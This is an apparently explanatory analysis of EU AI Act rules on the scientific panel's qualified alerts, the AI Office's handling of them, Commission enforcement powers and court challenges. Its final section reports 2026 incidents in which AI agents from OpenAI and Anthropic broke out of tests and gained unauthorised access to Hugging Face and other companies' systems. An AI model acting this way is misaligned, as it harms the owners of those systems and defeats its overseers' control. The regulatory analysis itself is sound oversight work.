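Twenty members can authorise a request for a developer's test results, but an alert needs the support of 31. This is a little strange, because even if the results alarm all 20 members, they must persuade 11 more to send an alert, most or all of whom will not have seen the results.

According to the preamble, a majority is required because an alert could have consequences for a provider. A majority also makes an alert more persuasive, since the AI Office would find it harder to dismiss 31 scientists than three who had worked together for years, and it gives the provider some protection against an expert with a fixed idea about its product.

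The rule's weakness is that the few members who best understand a narrow technical danger could all lose the vote, because the Commission chose members for different kinds of expertise. Others might vote against them only because they feel unable to judge the danger. Since a third of the panel can already ask for documents, the Commission could have also let a third send a lesser warning that didn't claim to speak for the whole panel.

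Members on the losing side can still write to the AI Office in their own names, and the Commission can act without an alert. But even a letter from 25 panel members is not a qualified alert, so the AI Office has no duty to handle it as one. The members could also go public, but they could not reveal confidential information from their work on the panel, so they might be unable to explain a concern based on a developer's documents. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the result of a failed vote, or even that a vote took place.

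### What an alert contains and whether it becomes public

Under Article 90(3), the panel's alert must describe the relevant facts, explain the panel's reasons, give the provider's point of contact, and include any other information the panel considers relevant. The panel doesn't have to estimate how likely or severe the harm is, propose a remedy, or hear from the provider before it votes.

Giving the provider's point of contact is a formality for a large company, but it could be hard if someone had released a powerful model anonymously for others to download. The article's reference to the provider of a model "with systemic risk" is also slightly too narrow, since the panel may send an alert because it suspects that a model not yet classified that way should be.

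The AI Office must provide a secure interface for sending alerts and for correcting, modifying, withdrawing or closing them. Article 18 requires a majority to issue an alert but does not specify who on the panel may change, withdraw or close one afterwards. It would be odd if a single rapporteur, perhaps under pressure from a developer, could withdraw an alert that 31 members had adopted. But if 31 members had to approve every correction, a wrong figure could stay in an alert for weeks. It would be sensible to let the rapporteur correct factual errors and to require a new majority for withdrawing an alert or changing its reasons. The panel could put this in its rules of procedure, though only with the Secretariat's agreement.

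The regulation contains no clear duty to publish an alert. Article 12 requires the Secretariat to publish "opinions or recommendations" from the panel's tasks but does not mention alerts. An alert is arguably a kind of opinion, since alerting the AI Office is among the panel's tasks and Article 12 requires the panel to work transparently. Even then, the Secretariat could withhold anything that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests, which might cover most of a serious alert.

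The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to require publication of alerts, with any information that identified the model or its provider removed. This would have let other researchers check the panel's reasoning without exposing a company to public suspicion before an investigation. The Commission did not add alerts to the list in Article 12. Removing this information might not have hidden the company's identity, because few companies develop the most capable models and the facts described would often be enough to identify one.

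## What the AI Office must do when it receives an alert

Under Article 19 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the AI Office must decide how to respond to a qualified alert from the scientific panel, normally within two weeks, but it can decide to do nothing.

### From receipt to decision

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and then "take a decision whether to launch any measures" under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. These range from a request for information to a request that the developer withdraw its model. If the AI Office launches no measure, it must close the alert.

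Requesting one set of test results would be enough to launch a measure, and the AI Office could do so without deciding whether the model is dangerous. It is less clear whether an invitation to talk would count. Article 91 lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it sends a request for information, so the dialogue is arguably one of the measures "provided for" there. But the dialogue only prepares for a request that the AI Office might never send. This could matter because a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. If dialogue doesn't count, the AI Office can't respond to an alert just by arranging a meeting and must either take a firmer measure or close the alert.

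Before launching a measure, the AI Office must inform the AI Board. Neither the Act nor the regulation sets a notice period, so in an emergency the AI Office could presumably tell the Board and contact the developer on the same day. After consulting the panel's chair, the Secretariat must also appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. These three need not have written the alert or even voted for it, and the Commission does not have to follow their advice. The AI Office does not have to consult anyone on the panel before closing an alert.

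Article 19 sets no test for deciding whether to act on an alert or close it. When the panel asks for a developer's documents, the AI Office must judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, but it only has to "evaluate" an alert. It could find the panel's reasoning convincing and still close the alert because another model seemed more urgent.

The developer has no part in this stage either. The AI Office does not have to tell the developer about the alert or hear its side before deciding, so the developer might never learn that the panel suspected its model.

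### The two-week limit

The AI Office must "process" an alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. Processing seems to include the decision, because the same paragraph covers what the AI Office may do "before taking its decision". Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* also reads the limit as two weeks to determine whether any action is needed. The limit does not cover the action itself, so if the AI Office decided on the last day to ask a developer for documents, it could send the request a month later without breaching Article 19.

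The AI Office can also postpone the deadline by asking the panel for more information, because the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives. For example, an alert sent on 1 March would normally give the AI Office until 15 March. If the AI Office asks a question on 12 March and receives the answer on 26 March, its new deadline is 9 April, more than five weeks after the alert. As with requests for assistance, the regulation does not limit the number of questions.

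The drafters seem to have copied this paragraph from the rule on requests for assistance. It refers to "the requesting member of the scientific panel" and to information to "substantiate the request", although an alert comes from the whole panel and is not a request. This makes it unclear who should answer. The member who led the drafting of the alert is the obvious choice, but if the answer contained a new argument, other members could fairly object that they had not voted for it.

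The panel would have more difficulty if the AI Office asked for something that only the developer had. For example, an alert might rely on outside tests of a model's hacking ability, and the AI Office might want to know whether the developer's own tests agreed. The panel could not get those results without a request for assistance, which the AI Office would have to approve. The alert could then remain incomplete for months because the AI Office had not obtained the evidence it was asking for. The panel's best reply would be that it only needs reason to suspect a danger, and that the Commission has its powers in order to get the rest of the evidence. But the regulation gives no one the job of settling that disagreement.

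Missing the deadline has no stated consequence. The alert neither closes nor triggers a measure automatically, so it would stay open.

### Whether an alert must lead to an investigation

The implementing regulation requires the AI Office to decide whether to act on an alert, but the Office can decide to do nothing because Article 90(2) of the AI Act uses the word "may". Recital 163 refers to alerts that lead to follow-ups such as investigations, but an article prevails over a recital.

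The recital still matters for interpretation. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an unofficial site about the Act, explains that authorities and courts read the articles in the light of the recitals. Here the recital and the articles are fairly easy to reconcile, because the AI Office's evaluation is itself a follow-up and the recital mentions investigations only as an example. Article 19 fits this reading too, since the AI Office would have nothing to decide if every alert required an investigation.

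The recital would be more useful for challenging a general practice than a single decision. If the AI Office closed every alert after a quick glance, a critic could use the recital to argue that the Office was defeating the purpose of Article 90. The recital would add very little to a challenge over one alert that the Office had read carefully and rejected.

### Closing an alert without giving reasons

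Article 19 does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert. The Commission did require reasons elsewhere in the same regulation, in its rules on the two kinds of request that the AI Office also has to process.

| | Alert from the panel | Panel's request for assistance | National authority's request for the panel's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit once complete | Two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks |
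| Test the AI Office must apply | None stated | Necessary and proportionate | Necessary and proportionate |
| Duty to give notice of a refusal, with reasons | None stated | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to inform the AI Board | Only when the AI Office acts | Regular reports on requests and decisions | None stated |

The AI Office must tell the panel why it will not ask a developer for a document, but it does not have to explain why it will take no action on a model that most of the panel suspects is dangerous. A court might infer that the Commission left out the duty to give reasons on purpose, since it included such a duty three articles earlier. The omission could also be an oversight, since the drafters copied the paragraph on time limits carelessly.

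Article 19 does not require the AI Office to notify the panel when it closes an alert. Members would presumably see the change in status, because the secure interface must include a function for closing alerts. The AI Office also has no stated duty to tell the AI Board about a closure. Member states would hear about alerts that led to measures but not necessarily about the others, although their representatives on the Board could ask.

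The regulation also does not expressly require the AI Office to announce that it has closed an alert. When the European Commission described the panel's work on 25 November 2026, it did not mention any alert. The panel had probably not issued one, but under these rules the AI Office could have closed an alert without the public hearing of it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), a later regulation on model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines, has fuller rules for ending a case. If the Commission opens such proceedings and then finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the developer's model, the Commission must first let that company give its views. The regulation gives the panel no similar right to comment before a closure, although the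 Commission adopted it 16 months after the regulation on the panel. The comparison is not exact, because these rules apply only once the Commission has opened proceedings, and it can turn down a complaint before then.

Neither the Act nor the regulation on the panel lets the panel appeal against a closure, but it can send another alert. Article 19 does not limit repeat alerts, and the AI Office must evaluate the matter and decide again each time it receives a complete one. Members who thought the AI Office had misunderstood them could rewrite the alert if a majority still supported it, but without the AI Office's reasons they would have to guess what to change.

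### Whether other rules fill the gap

The panel's rules of procedure probably cannot oblige the AI Office to give reasons, because they govern the panel's own work. Article 18 lets the panel add procedures for issuing alerts, which is separate from how the AI Office handles them. However, the rules need the agreement of the Secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, so the AI Office could accept a clause promising written reasons. No such clause appears to be public, and any promise would depend largely on the AI Office's goodwill.

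The panel has a better argument under general EU law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and the panel could point out that Article 19 calls the AI Office's choice a "decision". The AI Office could answer that Article 41 protects people in their dealings with EU institutions, whereas an alert passes between the Commission and its own advisers, and closing it changes nobody's legal position. Which argument would win is hard to predict. Even if the panel won, the AI Office would have to give it an explanation but not necessarily publish it.

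People outside the panel who live in the Union can use EU rules on access to documents to ask the Commission for a copy of an alert or a note explaining why it was closed. The Commission can refuse the request if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation. They could also complain of maladministration to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding. In practice, they would first have to find out about the alert.

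### Designating a model after an alert

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as one with systemic risk under Article 52 of the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Designation adds to the developer's duties but does not take the model off the market.

Suppose a developer trains a model using 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and the model performs as well as much larger ones. The panel can present the evidence in an alert, but the Commission decides whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class, using the criteria in Annex XIII. If training passes the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission itself. If the developer fails to do so, Article 52 lets the Commission designate the model once it becomes aware of it, including through an alert.

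Article 19 covers only measures under Articles 91 to 93, and designation is not one of them. If the AI Office already had enough evidence and wanted only to prepare a designation, it would have to close the alert on a literal reading. The Commission could still designate the model afterwards, but the two-week limit would not apply to that decision, and the Secretariat would not have to appoint the three panel members who advise on measures. The panel could give advice anyway, since classification is among its ordinary tasks. The AI Office may well avoid the problem by sending the developer a request for information first.

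Article 52(5) lets a developer ask for reassessment after the Commission has designated its model using the Annex XIII criteria. The developer must wait at least six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation, such as the loss of most of the model's business users. The Commission must take the request into account but "may" decide whether to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again, whereas the panel has no waiting period between alerts.

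### Discretion and a reasoned reply

There are good reasons to let the AI Office turn down an alert. The panel needs only reason to suspect a danger to issue one, and most members may have voted without seeing the developer's documents. If every alert led to an investigation, 31 experts could decide how the AI Office's small safety staff spent their time. The European Parliament's record of the Omnibus's passage, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, shows that MEPs wanted the AI Office to have enough staff who understood AI in depth. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission, unlike the panel's members, also answers to the European Parliament for its choices.

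These points support the AI Office's freedom to say no, but they are much weaker support for saying no without explanation. The AI Office has to evaluate the alert anyway, so it should have reasons, and writing them down for the panel would take little time. Panel members have already signed confidentiality declarations. If they knew why an alert had failed, they could correct a mistake or accept that they had been wrong.

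Written reasons would also make it harder to close an alert for a bad reason. Soares reported that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office could come under similar pressure over an American model. If it then closed an alert without explanation, the panel could not tell whether the Office had rejected the science or wanted to avoid a trade dispute.

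One drawback is that officials might worry about how their reasons would look after an accident. They might send the developer a token request for information instead of closing the alert and explaining why. This would waste some time, but it would produce documents that others could read.

The case for a public reply is less clear. Publishing a closed alert could damage a company over a suspicion that the AI Office had rejected, or show criminals what a model could help them do. But if the AI Office never publishes anything about alerts, outsiders cannot judge whether it takes the panel seriously. When it closes an alert, the AI Office could immediately give the panel and the AI Board its full reasons, then publish them once that is safe. It could also publish the number of alerts and closures each year.

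The Commission could make this compulsory without a new Act. It wrote Article 19 using a power in Article 68 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu). It could amend the regulation by the same procedure, in which a committee of member state representatives votes on the Commission's draft.

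## What the Commission can order and who can overturn it

If the AI Office decides within two weeks to act on an alert, the Commission can demand information from the developer, examine the model, or tell the developer to change it or take it off the market. It can also do each of these without an alert.

The AI Office would probably start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Articles 91 to 93 also allow a "structured dialogue" before each formal step but do not require one, so a developer can't refuse a request on the ground that no dialogue came first.

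### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, or any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Except for requests made on the scientific panel's behalf, the power depends on compliance rather than on whether a model is dangerous. This could matter for a model outside the systemic-risk class, because its developer has no duty under Article 55 to assess or reduce systemic risks and may not have broken any rule.

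The Commission can ask questions without an alert, but an alert may give it a firmer basis for some of them. Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers to assess any matter raised in an alert, including a danger that involves no breach.

A developer must answer a request under Article 91. According to Mondaq, companies can ignore a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, but Article 91 has no voluntary version for models. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for any errors in the reply.

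### Evaluations of the model

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model on two grounds, but must consult the AI Board first. It may assess compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular following a qualified alert", which makes an alert one possible trigger among others.

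The panel can send an alert about the danger of any general-purpose model, but the AI Office can use the risk ground to evaluate only models with systemic risk. If the panel warned about a smaller model, the Commission might have to designate it as a model with systemic risk first.

Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines, the access can extend to source code, the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces) and the computers that host the model. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. It may also require the developer to switch off logs that would track the evaluators, which makes it harder for the developer to learn what the evaluators are testing for.

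The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It normally has to choose them through an open call or another formal selection procedure, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A panel member could therefore help write an alert and later test the same model for the Commission.

The developer can object to an expert in writing. When the Commission assesses independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These factors could cover ties through an expert's organisation, which the panel's own ban on contracts largely does not cover. However, the Commission can end an appointment in response to a developer's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

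None of the listed factors covers an expert's existing opinion of the model, so a developer could still argue that someone who had formally called its model dangerous was unlikely to test it objectively. It would be safer for the Commission to choose panel members who did not draft the alert, especially if it expects the case to go to court.

### Changes, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

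- Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of model providers.
- Mitigation measures, such as stronger safeguards against misuse, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level.
- Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

The article does not mention alerts. An alert can't justify mitigation measures by itself, because the Commission needs an evaluation first.

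Oddly, on a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request a new safeguard but not before it requests a recall, which is more severe. EU law's general principle of proportionality should prevent needless recalls, since the Commission would have to explain why nothing milder would work. The wording may still be useful in an emergency, when an evaluation would take too long. But a recall would do little about a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

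The compliance measures also do not cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a developer skipped its risk assessment, the Commission could fine it but could not use this part of Article 93 to order the assessment.

During a structured dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The panel has no vote on the commitments, so the Commission could end a case that began with an alert even if most of the panel thought them too weak.

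Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission would probably have to prove an underlying breach, or formally request the promised measure and fine the developer for refusing. The 2026 regulation does let the Commission reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision to close them rested on misleading information, or if the risks change significantly.

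### The developer's right to be heard

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on policing products. Recital 164, as reproduced by Springlex, describes these rights as a safeguard where the Act's own rights are not enough. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond beforehand, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

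The borrowed rules apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). Legislators wrote them for national authorities that police products, so it isn't clear whether the 10 days apply to an ordinary request for information or only to a measure like a recall.

The Commission's 2026 regulation gives it a faster option. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a "prima facie finding", based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. This power would not help against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

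The interim power may not survive a challenge. Articles 91 to 94 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission wrote this rule under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and proceedings. A developer could argue that the power to block a product is more than a procedural detail and that only the legislators could grant it. The Commission could reply that proceedings would be pointless if the damage happened before they ended.

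### Fines

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission can fine a developer if it shows that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules on models, gave false or incomplete information, denied access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure under Article 93. It cannot fine a developer solely for building a dangerous model.

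Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed, but its right to see the file does not cover the panel's internal documents and correspondence. If the findings mentioned an alert, the developer could read at least a redacted copy.

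The 7% maximum fine that some reports cite, or €35 million if higher, applies to the practices that Article 5 of the Act prohibits, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* sets out. It does not apply to breaches of the rules on models. For the developer in the example, a 7% fine would be €1.4 billion.

Orders may matter more than fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and argued that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. But the Commission's main response to a developer that defies an order is still a fine. Article 101 refers in passing to "periodic penalty payments", which would grow until the developer complied, but it does not clearly empower the Commission to impose them. A company that expected to earn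 well over €600 million from a model might be tempted to keep selling it and risk further fines.

### Models that the developer has not released

An alert about a model that is still in training or testing would normally fall outside Article 90. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and prototyping before that point. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) is therefore too broad when it reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

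However, "placing on the market" can include some use inside a company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties on providers apply even when a developer uses a model only for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the Union. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to decide which European customers to ban from its chatbot. Andrš (2026) likewise warned companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

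The Act is difficult to apply to a model that a developer uses only to help build its next model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, called the Act's application to internal use an open question and gave arguments on both sides. His more persuasive argument for coverage is that a model needs tools and permissions to do useful research, so the developer builds it into an AI system. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service. Pistillo added that the opposite reading would be odd because the Act could then cover internal systems built on weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

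The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Research on a future model seems to fit this exemption fairly well. Many frontier developers also do this research outside the EU, which makes it harder to argue that they have placed the model on the EU market. The Act probably does not cover a model used only for research, although a court could disagree.

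| What the developer does with the model | Can the panel send a valid alert? |
|---|---|
| Trains and tests it before release | Normally no |
| Uses it only for internal AI research | Probably not, but disputed |
| Uses it to run a service for EU customers | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Releases it in the EU | Yes |

However, the Commission says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be before training ends. If this duty applies before release, a developer that failed to notify it would already be breaking the Act, and the Commission could try to stop the launch with interim measures.

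An alert can therefore come before public release, but only if the developer already uses the model in a way that the Act covers. Otherwise, the panel could have to wait a long time to issue one. Pistillo noted that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Panel members who learned of a danger during such a wait could draft an alert in advance and vote on it on the day of release. They could also warn the AI Office informally before then.

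### A developer's challenge in court

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision against it. Whoever loses can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. Together, the two courts make up the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The developer can challenge only acts that change its legal position. These would include a designation, a decision requiring access to a model, a recall and a fine. A request for information probably qualifies too, because ignoring it can lead to a fine. An alert or an invitation to talk does not qualify, because neither is binding.

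EU courts check whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure, got the facts right and gave adequate reasons. On complex technical questions, they usually give the Commission some latitude and look for a manifest error. They would probably not decide for themselves how dangerous a model was. If they annulled a recall, the Commission could make a new decision that corrected the mistake.

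Going to court does not suspend the Commission's decision. The developer can ask the judges for a suspension but must show that the matter is urgent and that it has a serious case. If the judges refuse, the model stays off the market while the case continues, which could take years. If competitors overtake the model in that time, winning the case might be worth very little.

The courts have more power over fines. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction", so judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own. They could cut a €600 million fine to €200 million, cancel it, or increase a smaller one. The developer can't escape a fine by dragging out the case, because the five-year limit on imposing one pauses while a court considers the decision.

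### A challenge to the Commission's refusal to act

The scientific panel almost certainly can't sue the Commission for closing an alert. The Treaty lets EU institutions, member states, and natural or legal persons bring cases, and the panel is none of these. An individual member is a natural person, but would have to show that the decision was of "direct and individual concern" to them. Since the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, the Court has required applicants to show that a decision affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else, and having noticed a danger to the public does not set a member apart in this way.

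Article 265 of the Treaty allows legal challenges to an institution's failure to act, but only if the institution had a duty to act. Article 90 of the AI Act imposes no such duty. In *Star Fruit* (1989), the Court rejected a banana trader's attempt to make the Commission take legal action against France, because the Commission was free to decide whether to act. A court would probably treat a decision not to investigate a model similarly.

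The case for a legal challenge is stronger if the AI Office never decides at all, because the regulation on the panel requires a decision. A member state could call on the Commission to decide and go to court if it did not respond within two months. The member state would not have to show that the matter affects it individually. But winning would only require the Commission to make a decision, and it could decide to do nothing.

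A company that builds products on someone else's model has a somewhat stronger position than the panel. If its complaint led the Commission to open proceedings, it has a right to comment before the Commission closes them. It could also argue by analogy with EU competition law, which lets complainants challenge a formal rejection in court. That argument would be weaker if the Commission had never opened proceedings.

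Members of the public have fewer options. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security. Anyone who went straight to court would face the *Plaumann* test, under which a danger that threatens everyone does not give any one person the right to sue.

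## Giving advice without an alert after the 2026 loss-of-control incidents

The scientific panel can also influence the Commission by advising the AI Office. Unlike an alert, this advice does not require a majority. The panel gave such advice in autumn 2026, after AI models run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without authorisation.

### The incidents and the first requests

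In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The platform was Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems during tests.

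Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told the Commission before they went public. The officials spoke on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and one left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, had already complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face incident was "silence".

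The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but at least some probably went out earlier, because Borak reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

Executive Vice-President Virkkunen said in October that the EU had asked all major AI companies about their safety and security measures, The Straits Times reported in *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. The Commission asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commission also asked about security, including whether companies ran models in environments the models could not escape.

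### The panel's questions

On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. The European Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: the loss-of-control incidents, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable ones). In her speech, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

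After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to new requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission says the requests covered three points:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment
- whether any of these incidents had affected the EU
- what the company had changed as a result in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices.

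These are probably the questions that Virkkunen said were sent on Friday 6 November, four weeks after the meeting. She described them to journalists in Lisbon the following Monday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The August requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but the Commission dates the panel's questions to after 9 October. This conflicts with Punto Informatico's October report that the AI Office had followed the panel's advice when it asked about those subjects. In November, Virkkunen said that requests for information always came first and that the Commission could still open investigations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was therefore probably right only in a loose sense when it reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies.

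By 9 November, the companies had answered the first, general requests and the AI Office was analysing their replies. The Commission's 25 November account mentions no reply to the questions about the incidents.

Virkkunen's explanation for the second round is fairly worrying. She told the journalists that both companies had reported incidents to the Commission, as the Act requires, but that it still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a hijacked German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which puts that case among incidents that cause no damage. (California has its own test for which incidents a developer must report.)

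The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and on priorities that needed scientific advice. Members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel was still planning most of its work nearly six months after its appointment, so the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were an early and unusually urgent contribution.

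### How the two routes compare

No qualified alert about the incidents, or about anything else, is public. Alerts need not be published, so the panel may have sent one.

The panel's questions also differ from a request for assistance, the formal procedure for getting a developer's documents. On a full panel of 60, the three options compare as follows:

| | Contributing questions | Request for assistance | Qualified alert |
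|---|---|---|---|
| Members who must agree | No fixed number | 20 | 31 |
| AI Office's time limit, once complete | None | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| What the AI Office must do | Nothing | Give reasons if it rejects the request | Decide whether to act |
| Panel's part afterwards | None guaranteed | Rapporteur and contributors may read the reply, if the AI Office allows it | Three members advise on any measure |

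Suggesting questions is by far the easiest option, because a member doesn't have to write a full argument or persuade 30 colleagues. If the AI Office accepts a question, the company has to answer it, just as it would after an alert. The suggestion also reaches officials while they are still deciding what to ask.

The drawback is that the experts depend on the AI Office, which can drop or soften their questions without explaining why. People outside the Commission and the panel can't tell which questions came from the experts. The implementing regulation also gives members no express right to read the answers to their questions. The AI Office may share the answers because it wants the panel's help, but in its account of the November meeting, the Commission does not say that the Office has done so.

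### What an alert would have added

The companies told the Commission about the incidents in July, so it did not need an alert to learn of them. Both companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list among the frameworks that address loss of control, and the Commission could ask them without an alert how they were meeting their duties under the Act.

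An alert might have sped up the AI Office's response. If the panel had adopted one at its meeting on 9 October and the Office had treated it as complete, the Office would have had until 23 October to decide whether to act. The questions about the incidents actually went out on 6 November, two weeks later. But the Office could have met the deadline by deciding to send a request, and still taken until 6 November to write it. The panel would also have needed time to draft the alert and find 31 votes, although it could have started in August.

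An alert would have made a clearer difference to the record by showing the Commission that most of the panel suspected a concrete danger, and why. If a serious accident followed, the Commission could hardly claim that nobody had warned it. Asking a company how many incidents it has had does not commit anyone to a view, because the question could come from a member who thinks the company's models are too dangerous to sell or from one who thinks the press has exaggerated.

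An alert would also have kept the panel formally involved in the case, because three of its members would have advised on any measures that followed. The November questions did not guarantee it a further role, so the panel may have no say in whether the companies' answers are good enough. This seems the most practical reason to have sent an alert, because judging whether a company has fixed a technical problem is harder than thinking of questions to ask it.

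But an alert would have suited these incidents badly in one respect, because Article 90 is about the risk that "a" general-purpose model poses. Several companies' models had escaped from tests, and part of the concern was how the companies ran those tests. The panel might have needed a separate alert for each model, with its own reasons and vote. The AI Office, however, could send the same questions to two companies and ask about every incident at once.

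The panel would also have had to explain why the risk mattered at Union level while the Commission was still asking whether the incidents had affected the EU. This is probably a smaller obstacle, because the panel needs only reason to suspect a danger, and a model that can break into an American company can presumably break into a European one. Punto Informatico also reported that the agents had attacked European websites.

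### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, which happened during testing, because it exempts research on models before release. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing phase itself, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face incident as an example. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

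The official's reading is sensible as policy but has little support in the text. Placing a model on the market normally means supplying it to someone for distribution or use, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face in this sense when its agents broke in. The Commission would have a simpler argument if OpenAI had already released the same model. The duty to assess that model's risks would then apply, and an escape during a later test would be obvious evidence of risk.

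An alert would not have avoided this dispute, because it can concern only a model that the Act covers. It might even have sharpened the dispute, since the panel would have had to name a specific model and the company could have replied that it was not on the market. A question about how a company has changed its safety practices is easier to defend, because those practices presumably also affect models it already sells in Europe.

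Advice therefore had the legal advantage of letting the Commission gather facts about the incidents before anyone had to decide exactly which models the law covered. But a company that objected to answering could still have raised the same argument in court.

### Early use of the powers

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the open letter to the Commission in summer 2026, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the Commission to use its powers "actively and early" and to concentrate on the small number of companies with the most capable models, because the AI Office had so few enforcement staff. She suggested starting with areas such as cyber risk, and warned against neglecting dangers such as loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot".

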